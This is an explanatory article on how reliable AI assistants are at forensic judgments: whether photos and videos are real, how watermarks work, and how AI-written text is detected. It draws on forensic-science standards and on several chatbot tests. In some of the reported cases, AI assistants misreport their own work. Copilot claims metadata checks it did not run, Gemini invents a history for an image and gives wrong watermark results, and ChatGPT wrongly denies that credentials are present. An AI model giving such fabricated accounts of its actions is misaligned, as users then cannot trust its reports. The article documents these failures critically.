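# How AI assistants should respond to forensic questions they cannot answer reliably

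## What a forensic judgment is and what makes one reliable

A forensic judgment is a conclusion about the origin, authenticity, authorship or cause of something, drawn from examining the thing itself. Fingerprint examiners, document examiners and radiologists make such judgments. People now also ask for them from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which accept pictures and files as well as text. One user uploads a photo of a flooded airport circulating on social media and asks whether it is real. Another has signatures from a bank card and a will and asks whether the same person wrote both. A third sends an X-ray of a swollen wrist and asks whether it is broken.

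An assistant could answer the last of these by describing what it sees, such as a thin dark line crossing the bone near the wrist. It could also state how strongly the evidence points one way, for instance that such lines are far more common in broken wrists than in healthy ones. Or it could give the verdict that the wrist is broken. A description only requires seeing correctly, and the user can often check it by looking. Stating the strength of the evidence requires knowing how often the feature appears in both kinds of wrist. A verdict also depends on how likely a fracture was before anyone looked at the image, and on how sure one has to be before giving it. The same steps separate "the two capital Rs differ" from "the signature is forged", though a fluent writer, human or machine, can move from one to the other within a sentence.

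### The standard set by forensic science

Two American reviews shaped most later debate about when to trust such verdicts. Congress ordered the first, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), after DNA tests had begun to overturn convictions based on older techniques. Its main conclusion was that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

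The second review came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) split reliability into two parts. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show it to be repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same result), reproducible (different examiners reach the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. A method has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case has shown in tests that they can use the method, and used it properly on the material in that case. Competence, for a person or an assistant, means meeting both conditions, with a measured, acceptable error rate for this kind of question on this kind of material.

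When a forensic method relies on human judgment, nobody can inspect its steps, because they happen in the examiner's head. PCAST therefore asked for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many items whose true origin only the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes. Casework can't replace these studies, because mistakes can go undetected. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake, but that calculation left out any mistakes nobody had found. Small tests can also mislead. An examiner who makes no false matches in 10 trials could still have a true false match rate as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence bound, and even after 100 trials without a false match the bound is 3 percent. Trying an assistant on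 a handful of photos is likewise too small a test to show that it is reliable, however impressive its answers.

Fingerprint comparison passed PCAST's test, though with more error than its reputation suggested. In an FBI study of 169 examiners, the false match rate was 1 in 604 and might have been as high as 1 in 306. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, it was 1 in 24 and perhaps as high as 1 in 18. Clerical mistakes may explain 35 of the Miami-Dade errors, but PCAST objected to excluding errors after the fact. Bitemark comparison failed badly, with false match rates typically above 10 percent, and examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

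Validity as applied is easier to forget. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter in the manual written for US federal judges, gives the example of a competent fingerprint examiner who faces a print more smudged than any in the studies. The error rate measured in those studies does not apply to that print. Skill at one task also does not establish skill at another. An examiner who can tell whether two notes have the same author may have no tested ability to tell whether someone made a note look like a forgery. An AI assistant's model is both the method and the examiner, so a new release is in effect a new examiner with no test record.

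### How the standard has fared

Scientists and statisticians largely supported the two reviews, but prosecutors and the Justice Department were much less happy with them. The National District Attorneys Association argued that some methods are not "scientific" but rest on experience, and so need no validation studies. The FBI complained that PCAST had ignored studies that met its own criteria. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that no one who wanted to do without empirical tests had named another way to establish that a subjective method works. That reply still seems hard to answer, although the Justice Department said in 2021 that PCAST's criteria were too narrow and that black-box studies are not always needed. The department has tightened its practice, and the FBI no longer lets its examiners claim zero error.

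Legal rules have moved towards the reviewers' position, but court practice lags behind. Under the official note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. The National Academies' guide reports that courts frequently admit comparison evidence without any limits, and the law professor Sara Gordon makes a similar complaint about Canada in The Canadian Press' *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (2026). In October 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026) reported that a judge had thrown out a 1985 murder conviction because it rested on bitemark analysis, but that prosecutors were still trying to keep the man in prison.

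Researchers who accept the demand for error rates but doubt the published numbers offer more useful criticism. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) used data from a fingerprint study to show that examiners leave many items unanswered, and that ignoring these gaps probably makes error rates look too low. *The Neglected Error* (2024) objects that both reviews concentrated on false matches and let examiners rule a source out on weaker evidence than they would need to rule it in. Wrongly ruling out a source is like missing a fracture in someone with a sore wrist, which can matter more than a false alarm.

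### Error rates, base rates and odds

Two numbers describe how well a yes-or-no test performs. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases (such as fakes or fractures) that the test flags. The false alarm rate is the share of other cases (such as real photos or healthy bones) that it wrongly flags. Calculating the chance that a particular verdict is right requires both numbers and the base rate, which is how common true cases are among the items people ask about.

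Take an invented assistant with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, and suppose that 10 percent of the photos people send it are fake. Out of 1,000 photos:

| | Assistant answers "fake" | Assistant answers "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake photos | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real photos | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All photos | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the "fake" verdicts are wrong, compared with 10 of the 820 "real" verdicts, or about 1.2 percent. Overall the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, but so is a program that answers "real" to everything.

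The same sum is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Here the evidence is the answer "fake", and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before the assistant answers, the odds that a photo is fake are 1 to 9. A "fake" verdict multiplies them by 9, making them 1 to 1, an even chance. PCAST's formula uses the prior odds against a fake, 9 to 1, so the probability that a "fake" verdict is correct is 9 / (9 + 9), again one half. A different base rate changes how often the verdict is right, even if the assistant stays the same. If half the photos are fake, the odds after a "fake" verdict are 9 to 1, and the verdict is right 90 percent of the time. If one photo in a hundred is fake, the odds are 1 to 11, and the verdict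 is right about 8 percent of the time.

Police sniffer dogs show the effect outside the classroom. The Canadian Press cites a New South Wales review in which 74 percent of more than 10,000 alerts by 17 drug detection dogs were false. The false alarm rate is a different figure, the share of drug-free people who triggered an alert, and calculating it would require knowing how many drug-free people the dogs sniffed without reacting. Even fairly good dogs could produce the 74 percent figure if few of the people they sniffed had drugs on them.

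The prosecutor's fallacy is the related mistake of confusing the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In the example that the National Academies use, blood at a crime scene is of a type that 30 percent of people share, and the suspect has that type. An innocent person has a 30 percent chance of matching. But in a city of a million, about 300,000 people match and nearly all of them are innocent, so based on the match alone, the chance that a matching person is innocent is far higher than 30 percent.

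Some forensic commentators conclude that examiners should report only the likelihood ratio. The examiner knows about marks and ridges, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case, which is for the court to weigh. A user who asks an assistant about a photo is in a similar position to the court, since the user may know who sent it and the assistant may not. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) reports growing support for this idea in Europe, but it also gives the best reason for caution, which is that the ratio depends on choices the expert makes, and different reasonable models can give different values. The range may be narrow when there is good data on how common a feature is, as in DNA work, but without such data the ratio is an opinion expressed as a number.

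### Leaning one way, and knowing how sure to be

Both error rates can move without any change in skill. An assistant that answers "fake" to nine photos in ten, whatever they show, has a detection rate of 90 percent. It also has a false alarm rate of 90 percent, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its answers carry no information. Such a lean towards one answer is response bias. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures it separately from the ability to tell items apart:

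ability: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

lean: c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The invented assistant has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero, which means it doesn't lean toward either answer. Suppose it keeps the same d′ but becomes more reluctant to say "fake", until its false alarm rate drops to 1 percent. On this model, its detection rate falls to 59 percent. If one photo in ten is fake, 87 percent of its "fake" verdicts are now right, up from half, but it misses about four fakes in ten. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each mistake does, so a newsroom about to accuse a photographer would choose a different setting from a doctor looking for a fracture.

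Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If an assistant says "80 percent sure" a hundred times, about eighty of those answers should be correct. Good calibration does not imply skill. In the example above, a program that gives every photo a 10 percent chance of being fake is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell fake photos from real ones. Calibration on one set of photos also often doesn't hold on another. An assistant tuned on a test set that is half fake would learn to attach 90 percent confidence to its "fake" verdicts, and would be wrong about half of them once people sent it their own photos.

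### What "inconclusive" means

Forensic examiners can qualify a conclusion or decline to reach one. A fingerprint examiner first decides whether a print has enough detail to compare, and may stop there. In an FBI-funded study of handwriting comparison, examiners used five ratings: definitely the same writer, probably the same writer, probably a different writer, definitely a different writer, and no conclusion. Scientific American's *Forensic Experts Are Surprisingly Good at Telling whether Two Writing Samples Match* reports that those with at least two years of training made fewer errors than novices and used the "probable" ratings more often. In the same article, the document examiner Linda Mitchell says that training is about making sure examiners know what they don't know.

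"Inconclusive" describes the evidence, or what the examiner can do with it. It does not mean the chances are even. If 10 percent of photos are fake and an examiner can learn nothing from this one, the chance that it is fake is still about 10 percent. It also does not clear anybody, although a layperson may hear it that way; the psychologist Mara Merlino told Scientific American that laypeople tend to want a plain yes or no. An examiner who finds everything inconclusive never makes a false match but is no help, and the way a study scores such answers can change its error rate a good deal.

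### Why a good explanation is not enough

In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. His print was remarkably similar to the one from Spain. According to the National Academies' account of the FBI's own inquiry, the examiners erred partly because they assumed the true source had to be among the closest candidates from a database search. An explanation listing the shared ridges could have been correct in every detail and still supported the wrong identification.

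Long experience has the same weakness. PCAST points out that casework seldom reveals the right answer, so examiners cannot know how often they are wrong or learn from their mistakes. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) recounts that firearms examiners have testified for over a hundred years that they can conclusively identify the gun that fired a bullet. Researchers now dispute this. PCAST quotes Judge Catharine Easterly, who wrote that a claim of certainty about toolmarks "has the same probative value as the vision of a psychic".

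An assistant can easily produce reasons for a judgment. Asked about the flooded airport, it may point to warped lettering on a background sign, and the lettering may well be warped. Suppose, to invent figures again, that such lettering appears in 30 percent of fakes and in 20 percent of real photos that have been compressed several times. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the chance of a fake from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If the ratio were 15, the chance would be over 60 percent, but the assistant could describe the sign in exactly the same words.

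## Is this photo or video real?

A user who asks whether a photo of a flooded airport is real may want to know whether it came from a camera or an AI tool, or whether it shows the airport, flood and day that the post describes. A photo can be genuine and still not match the post, for example if it shows an older flood somewhere else. An assistant can examine the image, search for earlier copies and news reports, or check the file for a hidden mark left by an AI tool. Most tests let the assistant choose the method, so a wrong answer often doesn't show which method failed.

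### Tests by journalists and fact-checkers

In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ten press photos to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked whether each photo was real, who took it, where and when. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, only 14 of 280 queries produced the correct place, date and photographer together. GPT-5, then the newest version of ChatGPT, did best but got all three right only a little more than a quarter of the time.

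A fact-checker could have found these answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which compares the colours and shapes of a picture with copies online. The chatbots mostly described the picture in words and then searched for those words. With a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the brown water, and got everything right, its only success in ten. Grok noticed the same plate and buildings but gave more weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and concluded that the photo showed Venice in Italy. One version of ChatGPT, o4-mini-high, mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, and the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

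All ten photos were real, yet every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza, saying a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in the news, although it had been widely published. Some verdicts changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot of a photo instead of the downloaded file. Copilot answered one query with a long report of metadata checks and database searches it had not done, and concluded that a photo of earthquake damage in Myanmar showed a cathedral in Moscow.

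The Tow Center's test set contained no fakes, so the test measures false alarms but not the detection rate. The set also had only ten photos, and one false alarm in ten is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 39 percent, by the same kind of bound that PCAST applied to forensic examiners.

*When AI Tries To Identify AI* (November 2025), an AFP report published by NDTV, documents the opposite mistake. A photo that drew more than a million views seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker charged in a corruption case, at large in Portugal. When people asked Google's AI Mode whether the photo was real, it identified it as authentic. AFP traced the photo to a web developer who had made it with Google's own image generator, Nano Banana. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also identified as authentic a fabricated protest scene from Pakistan-administered Kashmir that had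 been made with Gemini.

AFP picked these cases because they had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they show that users cannot rely on an assistant to recognise output from its own developer's tools. Rossine Fallorina of the Sigla Research Centre told AFP that models can only imitate, and cannot determine whether an imitation is distinguishable from reality. Test results from the following summer suggest that this explanation is too broad, at least for portraits.

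Chatbots usually failed to recognize unmarked AI-generated videos in a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. According to *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard's analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos of things that had not happened, such as an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Sora puts a visible logo on its videos, and the analysts tested versions with and without it. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, or 40 prompts per chatbot. Without the logo, Grok missed the fake in 95 percent of prompts, ChatGPT in 92.5 percent and Gemini in 78 percent. With the logo, the rates fell to 30 percent for Grok, 7.5 percent for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", which does not exist. NewsGuard doesn't name the model versions, but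 The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

These failure rates treat a chatbot's refusal to give a verdict as a failure, because it did not tell the user that the video was AI-generated. By that scoring, an assistant that always admitted it couldn't tell would do as badly as one that always answered "real". The chatbots rarely said that they could not detect AI content. Grok did so in 13 percent of tests, Gemini in 10 percent and ChatGPT in 2.5 percent. Yet an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot tell whether content is AI-generated, which raises the question of whether it should have given verdicts at all. Google replied that it had so far announced verification only for content from its own tools, and Gemini did recognise all five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro that the analysts tried.

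Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a longer trial in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, and after publication they asked again. In the first five months they counted 39 major errors. Full Fact gives no total number of questions, so this count cannot be turned into an error rate, but the list shows which mistakes the models made. Of the 33 errors from before publication:

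- 14 involve a fake or edited picture or video that at least one model accepted as real
- 10 involve genuine material to which a model gave the wrong place, date or event, such as a fire in Glasgow that Grok placed in Tel Aviv
- 6 have nothing to do with images
- 2 involve scenes from a video game and a television series that ChatGPT took for real footage
- 1 involves a genuine video that a model called AI-generated

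So even a perfect detector of AI images would have prevented only about half of the mistakes about pictures and videos.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and that its prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and told Full Fact that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The objection about links seems the most serious, because a model that cannot open a link has little information beyond the wording of the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT identified a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan as the back of a bus and a car boot sale, as one might expect if they had never received the picture. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it took place after Full Fact had raised the errors.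 By then Full Fact's own articles were online, and several models had corrected their answers by citing them.

### A controlled test on portraits

In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed the same images to people and to models, and repeated the questions often enough to separate skill from luck. None of the tests above did either. They started with 70 real photographs of faces from a public collection. In July 2025 they had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each describe every photo and make a new portrait from the description, bringing the total to 210 images. They set 12 aside for practice, which left 66 real photos and 132 AI-made portraits.

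Each of the 19 models saw four labelled examples and then judged the images one at a time. For each image, it had to answer REAL or AI, state its confidence from 0 to 100 and give a reason in one short sentence. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had each judged 20 images from the same pool after four practice trials with feedback. The researchers scored both groups by balanced accuracy, which gives real photos and AI portraits equal weight, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent.

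The adults averaged 85 percent, but the average fell from 88.5 percent for those in their twenties to 66 percent for those in their sixties. On 22 and 23 June 2026 the researchers tested 14 models. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, both scored 87.1 percent, about level with adults under 40. Four weeks later they tested five newly released models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 89.8 to 95.8) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6 percent. Over five more runs with different labelled examples, these two averaged 92.1 and 91.9 percent, while no June model averaged more than 84.5 percent.

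This jump came from new models, but newer or more expensive models did not always score well. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another of the July releases, scored 80.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a flagship model, scored 64.0 percent, far below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7 percent. A user who picked an assistant for its general reputation could have chosen one that did worse than the average person in their sixties.

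The two leading models made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only one of the 66 real photos as AI-generated but missed 17 of the 132 AI portraits. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also flagged 15 real photos, or 22.7 percent. Both models were better than people at telling the images apart. Their sensitivity, measured as d′ in signal detection theory, was 3.13 for Sol and 3.41 for Fable 5, against 2.33 for adults in their twenties. (Fable 5's figure includes a standard correction, because a perfect detection rate would otherwise make d′ infinite.) Response bias (c) was +0.44 for Sol, towards "real", and −0.97 for Fable 5, towards "AI", while people of every age were close to zero. Some of the other models were so biased that their answers were of little use. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled about two thirds of the real photos AI-generated, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled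 nearly every real photo correctly but caught only 9 percent of the portraits made by ChatGPT.

Stated confidence also improved between the two rounds. Most June models were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, averaging 87.5 percent confidence with 58.3 percent accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5 was 5.7 points underconfident. However, a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if it is equally sure of its right and wrong answers. Most June models were almost as confident when wrong as when right, while Sol was 8.5 points more confident when right and Fable 5 was 9.3 points more confident. These larger gaps are an improvement, but a user could still hardly use them to pick out the wrong answers.

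A single run also did not show how often verdicts changed. The researchers ran the test six times with different labelled examples, and across the 19 models about one image in four received a different answer at least once. Some of this variation was random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5 percent of its answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt, compared with 6.8 percent when they changed the examples. For GPT-5.5 the two figures were 9.1 and 11.4 percent, so most of its variation was unrelated to the examples. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent model, changing its answer on 11.4 percent of images over the six runs. Even GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5 percent accuracy in one run.

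The models' reasons were poor evidence for their verdicts. The researchers sorted 3,738 of these reasons by the visual cue they mentioned, and the most common cue was that the image looked too smooth. Answers that cited smoothness were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average on AI portraits, but 77.6 points less often on real photos. Answers that called an image natural showed the reverse pattern. A model that answered "AI" described the face as too smooth whether or not the face was real.

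Any cue that a model mentions almost only with one verdict will reverse in this way, so it is fairer to compare answers that share a verdict. "AI" verdicts that cited smoothness were right 12.2 points more often than those that did not, and "real" verdicts that cited skin texture were right 25.9 points more often. So the cues carried some information, though less than a confident sentence about waxy skin suggests. None of the models' reasons expressed doubt or appealed to intuition, whereas 49 percent of the human participants reported relying on a feeling. The format may explain some of that difference, because the models had to give their confidence as a number and their reason in one short sentence.

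### From test scores to a user's photo

Half the weight in this test went to AI-made images, which is probably far more than their share of the photos that most people want to check. Suppose that share is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 photos, Claude Fable 5 would catch all 50 fakes and also flag about 216 of the 950 real photos, so about four in five of its "AI" verdicts would be wrong. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for other base rates, gives the share of "AI" verdicts that would be right:

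| Share of photos that are AI-made | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19 percent | 75 percent |
| 25 percent | 59 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 81 percent | 98 percent |

The figures in Sol's column are less certain than they look because they depend on a single false alarm in 66 photos. The true false alarm rate could be as high as 7 percent. At that rate, only about 40 percent of Sol's "AI" verdicts would be right if 5 percent of the images were AI-generated. Fable 5 missed none of the 132 AI portraits, so on similar images its "real" verdicts deserve a good deal of trust, though its "AI" verdicts deserve little. Sol's "AI" verdicts are more informative than its "real" verdicts.

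Which row of the table applies depends on who is asking. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. But fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful, and a cousin's holiday photos are much less likely to be fake.

### Why the results differ so much

In NewsGuard's January 2026 test, ChatGPT missed fake videos in more than nine prompts out of ten. In July, another OpenAI model caught 87 percent of the fake portraits in a test by Kim and colleagues. Newer models explain some of the gap, but the tests also differed in almost every other way. The portraits were still images, each showing a single face at a fixed size, and the fakes came from two generators that were already a year old. NewsGuard's analysts typed a short question into a consumer chatbot, while the models in the portrait test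 were told to act as a careful forensic evaluator, saw four labelled examples and had to choose between two answers.

How the question is asked probably matters a lot. A chatbot asked whether a news clip is real may check the story and barely examine the picture. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported the story of the six-year-old's arrest, which was fabricated. The models in the portrait test had no story to check and were instructed to judge only the visible content.

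The mix of items can also make a bias towards answering "real" look like an inability to detect fakes. NewsGuard tested only fakes, so a chatbot that leans heavily towards "real" would fail nearly every prompt there but do very well on the Tow Center's set of real photos. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, missed 91 percent of the ChatGPT portraits, close to the miss rates that NewsGuard found, but accepted 98.5 percent of the real photos. None of the tests changed one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

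Two problems also weaken the comparison with people. First, the portraits have been online since August 2025, and the files reveal which ones are real, so newer models may have been trained on them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would inflate the models' scores. Second, the human volunteers were unpaid, and four in five took part on a phone, where they saw the pictures at a reduced size and could not zoom in. It is therefore safest to apply the finding that the best models beat adults of every age only to this set of portraits, under these conditions, in July 2026. The finding does not transfer to a later release of the same model, which could lean the other way.

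Reports from everyday use in the autumn of 2026 are mixed. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes asking Gemini about an image it had made of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Gemini correctly answered that the image was AI-generated or edited, but added that the original photo, without Grimace, dated from March 2024 at a golf club in Florida. Novak could find no such photo. When Gizmodo, where Novak works, asked about a fabricated picture of Elon Musk at a state dinner in September, Grok called it authentic and Copilot said there was not enough evidence to decide. These single tries can't establish error rates, but in the Grimace case Gemini gave a correct verdict along with an apparently invented history of the image.

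### What watermarks and signed metadata can show

Dedicated detection programs, which estimate from the image itself whether it is AI-made, can also be wrong. EDMO's *Audit* reports that three of the five tools NewsGuard audited frequently labeled real images as AI-made. Hive, a widely used detection service, gave a 96.9 percent probability that a genuine video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café was AI-generated, apparently because a light edit had blurred the background. Social media users then presented the result as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

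Provenance evidence shows where a file came from, so nobody has to judge it by appearance. SynthID, which Google launched in 2023, is a watermark that AI tools add to the images, videos and audio they produce. People cannot perceive it, but a matching detector can find it. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, with a digital signature that confirms who issued it. The common standard for these records, also known as Content Credentials, is C2PA. OpenAI uses both methods in its images because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A signed record can carry details about a file's origin and history, but copies of the file often lose it. The watermark holds less information, but it is part of the picture and survives more handling.

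When a detector finds a watermark, the evidence is usually strong. In July 2026 an image of the American senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, even though users had been sharing it as screenshots. This gave a clearer answer than examining the senator's skin could have. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* calls the case SynthID's first major success.

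A watermark proves less than many users will assume. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected SynthID mark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the content. A news photo touched up with an AI tool can therefore get the same result as an image of a scene that never happened. OpenAI advises developers to treat a detected signal only as evidence of that signal, not as the complete history of a file. People can also use AI tools to illustrate true stories, so the mark does not settle whether the pictured event took place.

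Until October 2026 the public had to know which company's checker to use. The checker in Gemini recognised only Google's own content, and OpenAI ran a separate page for its images. On 7 October Google opened SynthID.com, which accepts images, video and audio. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to check for content from Google's tools and those of its partners. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it covers AI tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. But the site cannot identify images from companies that use other marks or none, and it doesn't distinguish between a picture that AI made and one that AI only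 edited.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Novak gave SynthID.com a picture that Grok had made, and the site found no watermark. It said that a SynthID partner was unlikely to have made the image, but that another organisation might have, or that the image might date from before a partner adopted the watermark. That wording is accurate, but a user in a hurry could easily read "not detected" as "real". OpenAI tells developers that a negative result does not prove that a person created the content, or even rule out OpenAI's own tools. Ordinary copying and sharing can weaken or erase a signal, so OpenAI recommends checking the original file where possible. A company's checker can also miss that company's own images. Constantin notes that Reuters found in July that Meta's checker for its Muse Image models had failed to recognise some of the images they made.

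A missing mark slightly lowers the odds that an image is AI-made. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all AI images carry a mark the detector can find, and that 5 percent of the photos people check are AI-made. A negative result then cuts the odds of a fake by about half, from 1:19 to 1:38, so the chance of a fake falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Most of the confidence that the photo is real still comes from how few of the checked photos are fake. A negative result probably shifts the odds even less when someone intends to deceive, because they can choose a tool that adds no detectable mark.

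### Errors in the checks themselves

An assistant that runs the check can misreport the result. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini repeated its first SynthID answer for every later file in the same chat. Schenk, who works for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, uploaded a real photo and an AI-made one in turn, then did the same with two videos. Gemini reported no watermark in an AI-made file that followed a real one, and reported a watermark in a real file that followed an AI-made one. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. On 16 July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. Until then the safest course was to open a new chat for every file, which few ordinary users would have thought to do.

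The Intercept (2026) had received contradictory answers from the same feature in January. The White House had posted a doctored photo that made an arrested activist appear to be sobbing. Gemini first reported that SynthID showed manipulation with Google's AI, and the outlet published a story on that basis. In a second test, Gemini reported that the photo was authentic, and in a third, that Google's AI had not made it. The White House did not dispute that someone had altered the photo. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with signed metadata. When The Decoder gave it a Sora video that still carried its Content Credentials, GPT-5.2 answered confidently that there were none. A user with the same file could have checked it on the public verification page for Content Credentials.

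A detector can also flag pictures that seem to be genuine. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after SynthID.com launched, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The people who denied it could be mistaken, because they may not know what a colleague or a phone's editing software did to a picture, and "edited" can cover very small changes. The accusation is still serious, because a politician who appears to have posted a fake may find it hard to prove otherwise.

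The weight a flag deserves depends on how often the detector flags photos that no AI tool has touched. If half of all AI images carry a detectable mark and the detector wrongly flags one untouched photo in 1,000, a flag is 500 times as likely on an AI image as on an untouched photo. If 5 percent of the images checked are AI images, 96 percent of flags will then be right. If the detector instead wrongly flags one untouched photo in 100, only 72 percent will be right. Five disputed images are too few to show which error rate is closer to the truth.

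## Who wrote it: AI-written text and handwriting

A teacher may ask an assistant whether a student's essay is AI-written, and a family may ask whether the same person wrote two letters. Published error rates now exist for the first question, and they are low for the best models. The published figures for the second question come mainly from human examiners and a model released in 2024.

### Telling AI prose from human prose

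Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one document at a time, with a fixed prompt and no web access, tools or sample texts. It estimated from 0 to 1 how much of the prose came from AI and, separately, how much of the ideas did (the claims, events and structure that the author had decided on). An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI".

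A document's ideas and its prose can each come from a person or an AI, which makes four kinds of document. For example, a person can write up an AI's ideas, or an AI can write up or polish a person's. The main score is how often a model identifies both sources correctly, with each kind of document weighted equally. Random guessing would score 25 percent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) scored 27 percent, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 59 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 91 percent. On prose alone, they scored 55, 75 and 94 percent.

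For anyone who might face an accusation, the false alarm rate matters more than any of these scores. The researchers measured it on 9,687 English documents that they could trust were written by humans. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of them (0.01 percent) as AI prose and caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts in the full collection. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none and caught the same share. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged 0.1 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model that anyone can download, flagged 2.15 percent. The test shows that Carbon and Pangram are both much safer than DeepSeek's model, but it can't show which of the two is safer, because one false alarm in 9,687 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.05 percent.

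The rate was higher on newer text. Of 812 news articles published after the models' release, Carbon flagged 0.5 percent, or about four, as AI-written. Other leading models flagged up to 5 percent of such articles. Pangram had labelled the articles human, but nobody could confirm who wrote them. Newer AI models may have written some of the four articles Carbon flagged, in which case Pangram mislabelled them.

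Models also did worse when an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Carbon recognised the AI prose in 81 percent of these documents. Part of the drop comes from how the benchmarks define AI prose. They count any text that has passed through a language model, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2 percent of the words. A model that calls such a text human is marked wrong, but many teachers would agree with it. It is more worrying that a student who used AI only to fix grammar could receive a technically correct "AI" verdict and then be accused of having AI write the essay.

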